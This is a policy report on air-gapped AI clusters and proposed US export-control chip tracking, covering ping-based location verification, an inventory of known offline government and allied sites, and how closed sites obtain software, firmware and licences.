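# Air-gapped AI clusters and chip tracking: lawful offline sites, evasion, and how to check them

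## Air-gapped clusters and how chip tracking works

An AI cluster is a large group of specialised processors, most often Nvidia graphics chips, wired together to train or run AI models. Most clusters are on networks with some route to the internet. A minority are air-gapped, meaning they have no such route, because their owners don't want outsiders to be able to reach them. Intelligence agencies, weapons laboratories, armed forces and some industrial operators run computers this way.

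The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips, and several proposals would introduce chip tracking, which is any legal or technical arrangement for following chips after they are sold. Most of the proposals rely on location verification, which means producing evidence that a chip is, or is not, in a given place. In the leading version, each chip replies to a signal from a distant server. In Congress, the Chip Security Act calls for tracking, and a text that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would require exported chips to carry a mechanism for detecting diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow.

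A lawful owner of an air-gapped cluster cannot meet a rule that requires chips to reply, because replying would mean opening the network that the owner deliberately closed. If the rule exempts these owners, a smuggler whose chips have stopped replying can also claim to run a secure site.

### Three arrangements under one name

Under the common technical definition of an air gap, two systems have no physical connection, and data passes between them only when a person moves it. That wording leaves out radio. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) is a reply to a proposal to add the words "or wirelessly", posted on a mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body that sets rules for web certificates. Other sources use the term differently. The US government's national-security glossary, reproduced in the *logical perimeter* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, applies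 it to the point where a human reviews a system's output. TechTarget's *air gapping*, a trade-press guide, includes "logical" separation through encryption and access controls.

The strict definition of "air-gapped" is the useful one for a tracking rule. Under it, a computer system has no network connection of any kind to the internet or other less trusted networks. This definition still covers three quite different arrangements.

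The simplest air-gapped cluster is a single site with no outside network connection. Staff carry software and data in by hand. Messages from outside can't reach the cluster, so nobody can check the chips' location over the internet.

Some sites allow a one-way link, or data diode, which NIST's *Data Diode* entry defines as a device that lets data travel in one direction only. The restriction is in the hardware, which NIST's *unidirectional gateway* entry describes as "physically unable to send any information at all back to the source network". An operator can point the diode inward, so that updates enter a secret network and nothing leaves, or outward, so that a plant's readings reach head office and no commands return. A location check needs messages to travel both ways, so it can't run over a single diode. The New Zealand government's security manual, from the signals-intelligence agency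 GCSB, points out that a diode forces a site to keep separate paths for incoming and outgoing data. Two diodes facing opposite ways would in principle complete a loop, but any filtering or review at the border would add to the response time that the check measures.

Cloud companies use "air-gapped" for much larger systems called isolated cloud regions. Each region is a set of data centres for one class of customer, with private links between them and no connection to the public internet. Amazon opened one for top-secret US government work in 2014 and a second in 2021. Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data* (2021) reported that the second is more than 1,000 miles from the first, which is in northern Virginia. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, each region contains several separate data centres, and customers can run one system across both regions. Microsoft's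 equivalent has its own data centres, fibre and staff of US citizens, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret* (2021). Microsoft's announcement, *Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions*, describes these regions as both air-gapped and natively connected to classified networks. Its cloud for the lower "secret" level has three regions, which Microsoft says are over 500 miles apart.

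A chip in a region like this cannot reach the internet, but it can reach many other machines on its private network, some of them hundreds of miles away. A trusted server at one government site could therefore check the location of chips at another by timing their replies over that network, provided that someone with the right clearance operates the server. A rule that exempts "air-gapped" clusters without defining the term would excuse these regions from a check that may be possible there.

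### Why governments want to track chips

US officials lose track of an exported chip soon after its first sale. Exporters check their buyers against the Entity List, a blacklist kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that smugglers can easily evade this check with shell companies, which cost a few thousand dollars and take hours or days to set up but can take years to expose. Once a chip has shipped, neither exporters nor officials have a reliable way to learn who holds it. The paper recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then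 shipped them to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a 2025 article from an AI news site, cites a Financial Times finding that $1 billion of Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in three months.

Tracking could also make the controls narrower. Because officials cannot see where chips end up, they apply licensing to whole countries, which restricts many harmless buyers. CNAS suggests that licence applications for countries such as Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates could carry a presumption of approval for chips with location verification and a presumption of denial for chips without it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the government to explore location verification. But Transformer reports that Nvidia worries about losing the trust of foreign customers, and that the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet asked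 Congress for a review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In the same article, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argues that the policy only makes sense while Washington wants to restrict China's access to chips, and he doubts that this will last.

### The ping-based check

GPS is poorly suited to tracking chips because its signals rarely reach a chip inside a data centre, and a holder can fake them cheaply. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed an alternative in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Their method times a chip's reply to a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark server, to calculate the maximum distance between them. A later, unsigned paper with the same title fills in much of the procedure.

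Chip tracking starts in the factory, where the manufacturer gives each chip a secret number, the private key, and stores it in protected hardware. A matching public key goes into a certificate that anyone may read. Only the holder of the private key can produce a given signature, and anyone with the public key can verify it (Shirey, 2007, *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*). A valid signature therefore shows which chip replied. IAPS thinks the security modules already on Nvidia and AMD chips could probably support this check after a firmware update.

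The owner then has to let the traffic through, because ordinary firewalls block incoming pings. Graphics chips cannot run the exchange themselves, so a conventional processor in the same server does it. That processor should only pass on messages that the graphics chip has signed. If it could copy the chip's signing key, it could sign for the chip from somewhere else.

Once the connection exists, the landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is a fresh random value, and starts its clock. The chip signs the value and returns it. The landmark stops the clock and verifies the signature. Because the value is unpredictable, the chip's holder can't prepare replies in advance and store them near the landmark. The landmark repeats the exchange, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, which includes the least network delay.

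The arithmetic is short. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go out and come back. If *t* is the round-trip time in milliseconds and *d* the distance in kilometres, then

*d* ≤ 200 × *t* / 2 = 100 × *t*

Each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km of distance, so a reply after 5 ms puts the chip within 500 km of the landmark. Part of that time is spent signing the reply. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds and signing takes *p* milliseconds, the chip is at most 100 × (*t* − *p*) km away. Ignoring *p* gives an upper limit of 100 × *t* km, which is looser but still correct. Congestion and roundabout routes also loosen the limit without making it wrong. A holder who delays replies on purpose enlarges the area in which the chip might be, but cannot make it look closer.

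IAPS works through two cases using real network timings. The times here are round trips, double the one-way figures IAPS gives. A chip in Tokyo responds to a landmark in Osaka in 9.33 ms, so it must be within 933 km of Osaka, and that circle does not reach China. A chip that a buyer has secretly resold to Shanghai responds in 48.48 ms, so its circle has a radius of 4,848 km and includes Japan and most of China. This does not prove that the chip is in China, but IAPS treats the possibility as grounds for an investigation. Chips near a border must respond much faster. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule out Kaliningrad.

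A chip that is where it should be can still fail the location check, because internet traffic sometimes takes indirect routes. IAPS found that round trips between Seoul and Shanghai averaged about 356 ms, slightly longer than those between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. By the formula, a 356 ms round trip only shows that the chip is within 35,600 km of the landmark, which could be anywhere on Earth. The remedy is to use a landmark closer to the chip.

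The 200 km figure also applies only to signals in glass. Radio and laser links carry signals at close to the vacuum speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, so a regulator who wants a limit that nobody can beat has to allow 150 km for each millisecond of round trip. In the Tokyo case, this increases the radius from 933 km to about 1,400 km, which takes in part of north-east China, so the check no longer clears a properly located chip. Based on some experiments with real timings, IAPS guessed that this stricter limit might fail to clear such chips in more than half of cases.

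The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* sets a tighter bound than the plain fibre formula. Its method has landmarks ping one another, plots the delays against the known distances, and draws a curve that bounds about 95% of the measurements. The resulting circles are smaller, but they are statistical estimates, so a chip on an unusually fast private line could lie outside its circle. That could not happen with the plain fibre formula. Anyone drafting a rule should know which of the two bounds a vendor is offering.

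Both versions depend on the private key staying secret. CNAS notes that current Nvidia hardware cannot protect its secrets against an attacker with physical access, which a smuggler has. The cost of the landmarks is a smaller obstacle. IAPS first estimated that a few dozen would be enough, at under $1 million for several years. Transformer quotes a larger IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually.

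The same formula applies inside an isolated region. Amazon's two top-secret regions are more than 1,600 km apart, so a round trip between them by fibre takes at least 16 ms, and a landmark in one could only place a chip in the other within a radius of 1,600 km or more. A landmark in a neighbouring data centre of the same region would give a much smaller radius.

### What silence can mean

The signature on even a slow reply shows that a particular chip exists and has power, and the reply's timing limits how far the chip can be from the landmark, even if that limit is large. A silent chip, one that doesn't answer location checks for whatever reason, provides none of this information. At least four situations leave the same entry in the landmark's log, a challenge with no response.

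A chip that doesn't answer a challenge may be at a secure site that has no path for a reply. It may be in ordinary use, but the agent, the software that relays the challenge, has crashed or a new firewall rule blocks it. It may be without power, in storage as a spare or in transit. Or somebody may have diverted it and cut the connection.

The date a chip stopped replying does little to show whether it was smuggled or moved to a lawful offline site. IAPS lists as suspicious both chips that have never reported and chips that reported and then stopped. But a chip moved into a classified building stops replying on the day of the move, just as a smuggled chip stops on the day it leaves. If the 2,400 chips in Malaysia had been pinged, the record would presumably have shown normal replies from a local data centre and then nothing.

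The unsigned paper proposes comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only after a consistent run of bad readings, so that temporary network trouble doesn't trigger a flag. This does little to distinguish lawful silence from diversion, because a chip at a secure site and a diverted chip can both go years without responding. The paper acknowledges that chips are sometimes legitimately offline and proposes that owners report resales and decommissioning, but those reports depend on the owner's honesty.

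The effect on lawful offline sites depends on what happens when a chip doesn't respond to a location check. IAPS describes "region locking", in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify its location, and a milder form that slows some functions until the owner explains. Region locking would shut down every chip at a site with no link, along with the smuggled ones. If a missing response leads only to an inquiry, investigators have to use other evidence to tell which of the four causes applies, and neither paper estimates how often lawful chips fail to respond.

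## Who needs AI chips that never connect, and how many

Any estimate of how often lawful chips stop responding has to start with how many AI chips lawful owners keep offline. For a US export rule, the relevant figure is the number of advanced chips that sellers have shipped abroad to sites no landmark can reach. That is much smaller than the world total, because chips that stay in the United States are not exports, and chips abroad in an isolated cloud region may still be able to answer a landmark server inside that region, if the owner allows one. A regulator would have to estimate the number customer by customer, from contracts and press releases. Governments and vendors often publish a contract's value and occasionally its power capacity in megawatts, but very rarely the number of chips.

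### Classified clouds in the United States

The largest offline demand on the public record comes from US government work at the secret and top-secret levels, the upper two of the three main classification levels, according to the German broadcaster DW. A computer system needs official approval before it can hold such data. Microsoft obtained approval for its top-secret cloud regions under ICD 503, the intelligence agencies' directive on accepting the security risks of a computer system. The buildings that house those regions also meet ICD 705, which covers the rooms where agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. The armed forces use a parallel scale of "impact levels", where level 6 is the standard for secret data. The need for these approvals largely explains why cloud companies build separate regions for this work.

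Besides its two top-secret regions, Amazon has a secret region opened in 2017 and a newer one, Secret-West, in the western United States (AWS, 2025). In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for US government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. That figure doesn't show how much capacity will be offline, because it combines the top-secret and secret regions with GovCloud, a connected service for sensitive but unclassified work, and Amazon hasn't published the split. Construction was due to begin in 2026, so the 1.3 gigawatts is planned capacity.

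If each AI chip draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, networking and host processors, 1.3 gigawatts would run about 650,000 chips. The 2-kilowatt figure is a rough assumption, not Amazon's. If only a tenth of the capacity went to the classified regions, they would still have 65,000 chips.

Microsoft put Nvidia's H200 chips into its secret and top-secret clouds in December 2025. According to Microsoft's *Unlocking New Possibilities* (2025), a customer starts with eight chips, and deployments "can scale up to thousands of GPUs". Microsoft says it is adding more H200s but hasn't disclosed how many it has installed in either cloud.

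Oracle runs 10 cloud regions for the US government and its customers, according to Edwards (2026) in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*. Some of those regions handle unclassified work and others top-secret and special-access programmes, so fewer than 10 are isolated, but Oracle doesn't give the number. Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud, which the US Air Force has chosen. CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to the large AI laboratories, is a newer entrant. Constantin (2026) reports in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that CoreWeave will run its platform inside SCIFs, the sealed facilities that agencies use for classified intelligence, while the contractor Leidos handles accreditation. The offer includes model training, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos, CoreWeave Partner on Secure AI for National Security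 Missions*. Training usually takes far more chips than answering analysts' queries, so this could become a large offline cluster, though neither company has given a size.

Contracts for commercial AI models are easier to find than details of the hardware they run on. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 became available in Microsoft's secret and top-secret clouds in January 2026, according to Microsoft's *Azure Government* blog. In May, the Pentagon, now called the War Department, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle to put their AI on its networks at impact level 6 and the more restricted level 7. At the end of June, the software company Palantir offered a system that lets agencies train Nvidia's open models on isolated machines and keep the resulting weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (Mitchell, 2026, *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped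 AI for agencies*).

Adding these deals together would count the same chips more than once. The eight companies include Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own the classified clouds, and OpenAI, whose models run on chips another company has installed. A Palantir system may sit in an agency's own server room or in a cloud region the agency already rents. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* release gives no contract values or hardware. Its figure of 1.3 million users is for GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, which the Navy has designated for controlled unclassified information, so it is a poor guide to classified use.

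Defence contractors are a second source of demand inside the United States. Amazon says that contractors with classified programmes generally had to build and maintain their own computer systems on site. In June 2026 it opened its secret region to them through private, dedicated network links, with the aircraft and weapons maker Northrop Grumman as the first user. Oracle (2026) had announced a similar service in March. Amazon has also set up a $1 billion framework of credits to draw intelligence agencies onto its cloud. If contractors and agencies take up these offers, some work will move from single offline rooms to isolated regions. Inspectors would then have fewer sites to visit, and more of the chips would be within reach of a landmark server.

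### US weapons laboratories

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the US nuclear weapons programme, has its own legal reason to keep chips offline. Under US atomic energy law, information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons is Restricted Data, which has separate rules from ordinary military secrets. The NNSA's laboratories keep this work on closed networks, where they run supercomputers including El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore and Venado at Los Alamos.

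In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud for Secret/Restricted Data, set up with Amazon, which it says is the first authorised for such data across the whole enterprise. The cloud links laboratories, production plants and other sites, so it resembles an isolated region more than a single sealed site. It will host the agency's first work under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for using AI in science. NNSA hasn't said how many accelerators the cloud contains or whether they belong to Amazon's existing secret regions, so a regulator who listed the cloud and those regions separately could again count the same chips twice.

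### Allied forces and intelligence agencies

All of the sites above are in the United States, so an export rule would not cover their chips while they stay there. Exported chips that are kept offline are mostly used by allied governments, and France is the clearest example.

The French Ministry of the Armed Forces ordered a classified AI supercomputer from the US computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecoms company Orange. The ministry called it the largest of its kind in Europe and planned to have it delivered to Mont-Valérien in Suresnes, just outside Paris, in autumn 2025 and fully operating by the end of that year. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race* reports that the machine was inaugurated under the name Asgard and is on an air-gapped classified network. The ministry wants it isolated because it plans to train models on raw recordings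 from radar, sonar and electronic-warfare equipment, which it cannot put in a public cloud. A regulator can therefore learn where the cluster is and what it is for, but the number and make of its accelerators remain undisclosed.

Published figures allow a closer estimate of the chip count in a second French machine, EXA1-HE, which works for the nuclear weapons simulation programme of the CEA, France's atomic energy commission. insideHPC (2024) reports 477 nodes, or separate computers, built on Nvidia's Grace Hopper, which joins a graphics chip to a conventional processor. The machine's peak speed is 104 petaflops, or about 218 teraflops per node. One Grace Hopper can reach about 67 teraflops, so each node probably holds four, and the machine about 1,900. Its isolation is also an inference, though a safe one. CEA's *Defence computing facilities* page describes the main computing infrastructure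 at its Bruyères-le-Châtel site as reserved for defence programmes, and a separate secure centre there has served defence companies since late 2022.

Other allies have bought an offline version of a commercial cloud, most visibly from Google. *Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world*, by Gupta and Haridas of Google, lists NATO's communications agency, the German armed forces, the UK Ministry of Defence and Singapore government agencies among the customers for Google Cloud Air-Gapped. They write that the system can stay disconnected "in perpetuity" and that Google cannot reach into it or shut it down. This is part of the appeal for a foreign government, which wants to keep its data secret and to know that a US company, perhaps under orders from Washington, can't switch off its computers. A tracking rule that disabled chips after a missed check would take that assurance away.

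The UK contract is the largest with a published value, which Google Cloud (2025) put at £400 million in September 2025. If the ministry spent all of that on accelerators, at an assumed £30,000 each with servers and networking, it would get about 13,000. The true number is almost certainly far lower, because the contract is for a general cloud service that includes storage, ordinary processors, software and a dedicated team in the UK. By comparison, the Financial Times traced $1 billion of Nvidia chips smuggled into China in three months, nearly twice the value of the whole UK contract.

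NATO's purchase is smaller, or at least described more vaguely. In November 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced a "multi-million-dollar" contract for classified work at the alliance's Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre, with installation to follow over the next few months. In Germany, the armed forces' IT company will set up two physically separate clouds in the military's own data centres. heise online's *Bundeswehr relies on Google Cloud* says they will process both open and protected data, so some of the work behind the air gap won't be secret. They are due by the end of 2027, according to Techzine's *Google to provide air-gapped Distributed Cloud to German Bundeswehr*. A site may not be running until two years or more after the contract is signed, so a regulator counting the chips that are offline today should leave the German ones out.

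Oracle competes for the same customers. It offers defence and intelligence organisations an air-gapped region that they or a local partner operate, and its datasheet cites the need to keep sensitive data inside national borders (Oracle, 2026). Having a partner operate the region complicates a written attestation (a signed statement from a company or official), because the customer, operator and vendor may each know different things about where the chips are.

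### Industrial sites, banks and AI developers

Most evidence of demand for offline AI chips outside government is sales material. Companies do have plausible reasons to disconnect. An attacker who reaches a power station's control network can damage equipment or endanger staff, and a chip plant or drug maker has manufacturing recipes that competitors would like to steal. Banks and hospitals work under strict rules on customer and patient data. Vendors so pitch offline systems to many kinds of regulated business. Oracle lists financial services and healthcare as markets for its isolated regions, and Oracle (2025) added telecoms companies when it launched a smaller system that "can be disconnected from the internet". That wording doesn't show how many buyers disconnect it.

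Some reasons for running AI on-premises don't require an air gap. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions of the on-premises cloud that Google sells, one fully disconnected and one connected. In the same announcement, the head of Samsung SDS, the Korean group's IT company, credits the product with better predictive maintenance in manufacturing. He mentions shorter delays and control over intellectual property, both of which a factory can get from a connected machine on its own premises. The announcement doesn't say which version Samsung SDS uses, so a regulator should not record it as an air-gapped site without asking.

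Some regulated companies have already chosen a connected cloud over an air-gapped one. Gupta and Haridas report that the French energy company EDF, the insurer MGEN and the financial company Qonto are building on a cloud run by S3NS, a French operator. The cloud uses Google Cloud Dedicated, which normally keeps a link to Google but can run for up to 12 months without it. The defence company Thales is also a customer. These firms wanted strong legal and technical control over their data and found they could get it without an air gap.

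A rule about where data must stay does not by itself stop a chip from answering a location check, because neither the challenge nor the signed reply contains customer data. TechNet, a US technology lobby group, objects that foreign governments could still see remote checks as letting the United States see into their infrastructure. That is a serious diplomatic problem for a tracking rule. But if a government refuses the check for that reason, an exemption for air-gapped sites would be the wrong remedy for a bank there, because the bank's cluster is connected.

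Many of the offline systems on sale are also very small. Oracle says it can fit an isolated region into as few as three racks, the cabinets that hold servers. Deutsche Telekom offers Google's air-gapped cloud from four racks, in its own data centre or the customer's building. Four racks would hold 128 accelerators if each had four servers with eight accelerators apiece. Storage, networking and ordinary processors also need space, so a starter system might have a few dozen accelerators or none. On the same assumption, a hundred starter systems would hold at most 12,800 accelerators, which is comparable with one large cluster. However, BIS could receive a hundred separate exemption requests for them.

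AI developers are the group with the least public evidence of air-gapped clusters. A developer might isolate a cluster to protect its model's weights, because a thief who copies those files has the model without paying for its training. Removing every outside connection closes the easiest route for copying them. But developers normally want to serve their models to customers over the internet, so isolation suits training and internal research better than the finished product. Under the classified contracts, developers instead send copies of their models into a customer's closed network, mainly to protect the customer's data. A developer's air-gapped training cluster abroad would matter a great deal to a tracking rule, since it could hold more chips than all the allied sites above. Until a developer declares one, a regulator should record the number of chips in this group as unknown rather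 than zero.

### The published inventory

The table lists the main sites and programmes, with those in the United States first. "Undisclosed" means that the owner or vendor has published neither the number of accelerators nor a power figure in megawatts.

| Site or programme | Owner or customer | Country | Type of isolation | Accelerators or megawatts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI expansion | Amazon | United States | Isolated cloud regions, plus connected GovCloud | Nearly 1,300 MW planned, split undisclosed | Amazon |
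| Azure Government Secret and Top Secret | Microsoft | United States | Isolated cloud regions | Undisclosed; product scales to "thousands" | Microsoft |
| Government cloud regions | Oracle | United States | Isolated regions and connected ones | Undisclosed; 10 regions in all | Edwards |
| Secret/Restricted Data cloud | NNSA, with Amazon | United States | Closed network linking several sites | Undisclosed | NNSA |
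| Classified AI cloud | CoreWeave and Leidos | United States | Sealed facilities; network links undisclosed | Undisclosed | Constantin |
| Asgard | Armed forces ministry | France | Air-gapped classified network | Undisclosed | Army Recognition |
| EXA1-HE | CEA | France | Defence site; isolation inferred | 477 nodes, probably about 1,900 accelerators | insideHPC |
| Sovereign cloud | Ministry of Defence | United Kingdom | Air-gapped Google cloud | Undisclosed; £400 million contract | Google Cloud |
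| Joint analysis centre cloud | NATO | Hardware location undisclosed | Air-gapped Google cloud | Undisclosed | Google Cloud |
| Armed forces private cloud | Bundeswehr | Germany | Two separate air-gapped clouds, due by end of 2027 | Undisclosed | Techzine |
| Government agencies' cloud | Several agencies | Singapore | Air-gapped Google cloud | Undisclosed | Gupta and Haridas |
| Manufacturing AI | Samsung SDS | Undisclosed | On-premises; connected or air-gapped undisclosed | Undisclosed | Sambi |

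There is no public count of exported offline AI chips, and EXA1-HE is the only foreign site with a hardware figure. If that machine is isolated and has four accelerators in each node, at least about 1,900 exported chips are offline. We can't estimate an upper limit, because Asgard alone could multiply the total several times over and nobody has published its size.

A count of air-gapped racks would overstate how much hardware a rule aimed at advanced AI chips would cover. Google now sells its on-premises cloud with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, but many other servers in an air-gapped cloud run databases or email on ordinary processors.

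### Who says air-gapped sites are common

TechNet opposes the Chip Security Act as drafted, partly because, it says, data centres "frequently operate in secure or air-gapped environments with limited connectivity by design". It gives no number, survey or definition, and it groups sites with limited connectivity together with sites that have none. An operator with limited connectivity may be able to open a path for one signed message to one approved server, so only a site with no connection is out of reach. The claim is also about data centres rather than AI chips. It could be true because many small server rooms are offline, but rooms without accelerators are irrelevant to the bill.

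Vendors also count different things. Google lists organisations that have "selected" its air-gapped cloud, including the German armed forces, who don't expect to have theirs running until 2027. Oracle refers to the thousands of defence contractors that might need isolated computing, which are potential customers, not installations. Both companies have an interest in making demand look large, as does a lobby group that wants Congress to drop a tracking requirement.

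The published record could also be an undercount. Intelligence agencies have little reason to announce what they buy, and a foreign agency may never disclose an offline cluster. Amazon's account of contractors who had to build their own classified systems implies that many small offline sites exist, at least in the United States. So TechNet may be right that air-gapped sites are numerous. But evidence is missing for the claim that matters to the bill, that a substantial share of exported AI chips sit in them.

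BIS could learn much of this without waiting for a tracking law. Exporters already name the buyer and quantity in licence applications, and BIS could also ask them whether the chips will run without an outside connection. Google supplies the hardware for every air-gapped system it sells, so its records should show how many accelerators went to each customer. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Eviden, the French company that built EXA1-HE, should have similar records. Allied ministries that won't reveal an exact number might agree to give a range in confidence, such as 1,000 to 5,000 chips.

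The answers would be most useful if they also covered private links between sites. Suppose an allied ministry reports 3,000 chips in two data centres. If a closed network joins the two, a landmark server in one could check the chips in the other. Otherwise, all 3,000 belong in the count of chips that no remote landmark can reach.

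## Setting up and supplying an AI cluster with no outside connection

An offline AI cluster needs the same supplies as a connected one, including software, licences, data and spare parts. Its operators have to carry these into the site, and carry results and error reports out. Any check on the chips would have to use the same routes, so a regulator who knows them can tell which checks are feasible at a closed site. Chip makers publish installation guides for disconnected sites, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, publishes its user manual for moving files on and off its classified network.

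### Testing before the boundary closes

Faulty hardware is easiest to deal with before the cluster is disconnected. Until then, the manufacturer's engineers can log in from outside to find the fault, and the operator can send a bad board back for a replacement. US weapons laboratories have used this period to run unclassified science on their new machines. Livermore's Sierra supercomputer spent months of 2018 simulating astrophysics, climate and medicine while staff looked for bad components, according to The Verge's *America's nuclear arsenal relies on this brand-new supercomputer* (2018). That October, *With Sierra, NNSA Embraces Heterogeneous Supercomputing* (Feldman, 2018) described Livermore's engineers as preparing the machine for its official job, simulating nuclear weapons.

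The laboratory had followed the same order with an earlier machine, Sequoia. Researchers ran record simulations on all 1,572,864 of its cores before the weapons programme took it over (*Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work* and the reports listed with it). Venado, at Los Alamos, also did general research before it moved to a classified network in 2025, in August according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026).

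The operator has to decide how long this open phase lasts. Every extra month delays the secret work that justified buying the machine, but a short phase leaves more weak parts to fail after the machine is cut off. The first sign of such a failure is usually a job that keeps crashing on the same node, or one node that runs slower than its neighbours. Small test jobs can miss faults in the wiring between nodes, which may appear only when one job spans them all, so it makes sense to run at least one job across the whole machine, as the Sequoia researchers did.

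The open phase is the last time a distant landmark server could ping the chips in the building where they will stay. A ping-based check takes seconds, and Sierra's open phase lasted for months. The check would tie each chip's identity to a site on a known date, but it would not show where the chip was later. All three examples are American, and an allied ministry might skip the open phase by installing its machines directly in a closed building.

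### Copying software into an internal mirror

In a connected cluster, the nodes download most AI software from an online store called a registry. The software comes in containers, which are packages that bundle a program with the libraries it needs. Nvidia's GPU Operator, a program that installs and maintains drivers across a cluster, is downloaded the same way. At a closed site, staff have to build a mirror, an internal copy of everything the nodes would otherwise download, and configure every node to use it.

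Staff first copy the containers on an outside workstation with full internet access and pack them into one archive file, as in Nvidia's *Deploy GPU Operators in a disconnected or airgapped environment*. For the most restricted sites, Nvidia tells them to put the archive on a portable disk and take it to the site's security team for review. Once the team approves it, staff unpack it into the private registry and set each tool to download from there instead of from the internet.

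Besides containers, AMD's *Air-gapped Installation Guide* has the operator mirror a compiler and the header files for the exact version of Linux on the nodes, because part of the driver is compiled during installation. If the mirror lacks one of these packages, or holds headers for a different version, the build fails and the node starts without usable accelerators. To catch this early, AMD has the operator query the mirror for the packages before installing anything.

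Operators can isolate a cluster to several degrees, and vendors label these loosely. In the setup that Nvidia's guide classes as fully air-gapped, nodes get their containers from a local registry and the driver gets its packages from a local repository. In the next less isolated setup, nodes still reach an internet registry through a proxy, a relay machine that forwards approved requests. Yet the guide's note on installing on Red Hat's OpenShift software includes the proxy setup among its "air-gapped environments". IBM's *Installing the NVIDIA GPU Operator* also covers an air-gapped cluster, but requires a "jump host", a machine that can reach both the internet and the internal network.

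Under the strict definition, a cluster with a live jump host or proxy isn't air-gapped. It could probably answer a landmark server, although the relay would slow the reply. So a regulator told that a cluster is air-gapped should ask for a diagram of how software gets in, rather than rely on the product name or the vendor's guide.

Truly air-gapped clusters get software patches later than connected ones. When Nvidia releases a fix, a connected cluster can have it the same day. For a closed site, somebody outside has to notice the release and download it, the security team has to review it, and staff then have to carry it in, load it onto the local mirror and find a time to restart the machines. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) describes how users at DISA, the US armed forces' IT agency, often had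 to burn CDs by hand to move data between unclassified and classified systems. In June 2025 the agency announced approval for an Amazon-built link to carry data between its unclassified and secret software-development systems. Mohseni calls the link faster but gives no times for either method, so the time saved is unknown.

Some sites may prefer to change their software as little as possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for sites that run already trained models under threat from the most capable states. Its operating constraints include fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. Fixed software requires fewer deliveries across the boundary, which gives attackers fewer chances to insert malicious code, but known bugs stay in place longer.

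Patch delay also affects tracking. Existing chips would need a firmware update for the IAPS location check, and at a closed site that update would have to come in by disk or one-way link and wait in the same queue as everything else brought in. If owners had 30 days to install new firmware, a connected data centre might manage easily while a weapons laboratory might find it impossible.

### Licences without the vendor's server

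Some Nvidia software needs a licence to run properly. The main example is vGPU, which lets several virtual machines (simulated computers on one physical server) share a graphics chip. A closed site can't reach Nvidia's online licence service, but Nvidia offers customers with private or disconnected networks the Delegated License Service (DLS), a licence server they run on their own premises.

Nvidia's *Integrating License Services* lists four steps for setting up the on-site DLS for its Omniverse simulation software. On Nvidia's online portal, an administrator first creates a "license server", which at this point is only a record of the licences the site will hand out. The administrator then registers the DLS with the portal, binds the record to it, and installs the record on it. Because the DLS has no connection to the portal, someone has to download the record as a file and upload it to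 the DLS by hand. VMware, whose software often hosts these virtual machines, describes the same manual transfer.

After that, the exchange happens entirely inside the site. Each virtual machine has a small token file with the local server's details. The machine borrows a licence over the internal network when it starts and returns it when it shuts down, according to Nvidia's vGPU documentation.

Two time limits apply, one to each machine's licence and one to the file from the portal. According to Nvidia (2025), a virtual machine that crashes or loses power keeps its licence for seven days, after which the server can lend it to another machine. Administrators can shorten that period. Since version 3.4 of the licence system, the file from the portal has been valid for three years from the day of download, so any time it spends in security review counts toward the three years. Before the file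 expires, the administrator has to download a new one and carry it in.

A site with an isolated machine and no internal network can instead use a node-locked licence, a file that staff install on that machine. Nvidia has supported this since vGPU version 15. It removes the need for a licence server, but a large site would have to manage a separate file for each machine.

A machine without a licence slows down instead of stopping. Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* describes restrictions in two stages, 20 minutes and 24 hours after the machine starts. According to Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference*, an unlicensed virtual GPU also loses CUDA, the Nvidia programming platform most AI software depends on. The usual symptom is therefore a user's complaint that a machine has become slow. The licence server may have crashed, or machines that were not shut down properly may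 have used up the pool of licences. Upgrading in the wrong order can also cause the problem, because version 18 of vGPU fails to get licences from a DLS older than 3.4. To guard against a crash, a site can run up to nine DLS servers that take over from one another.

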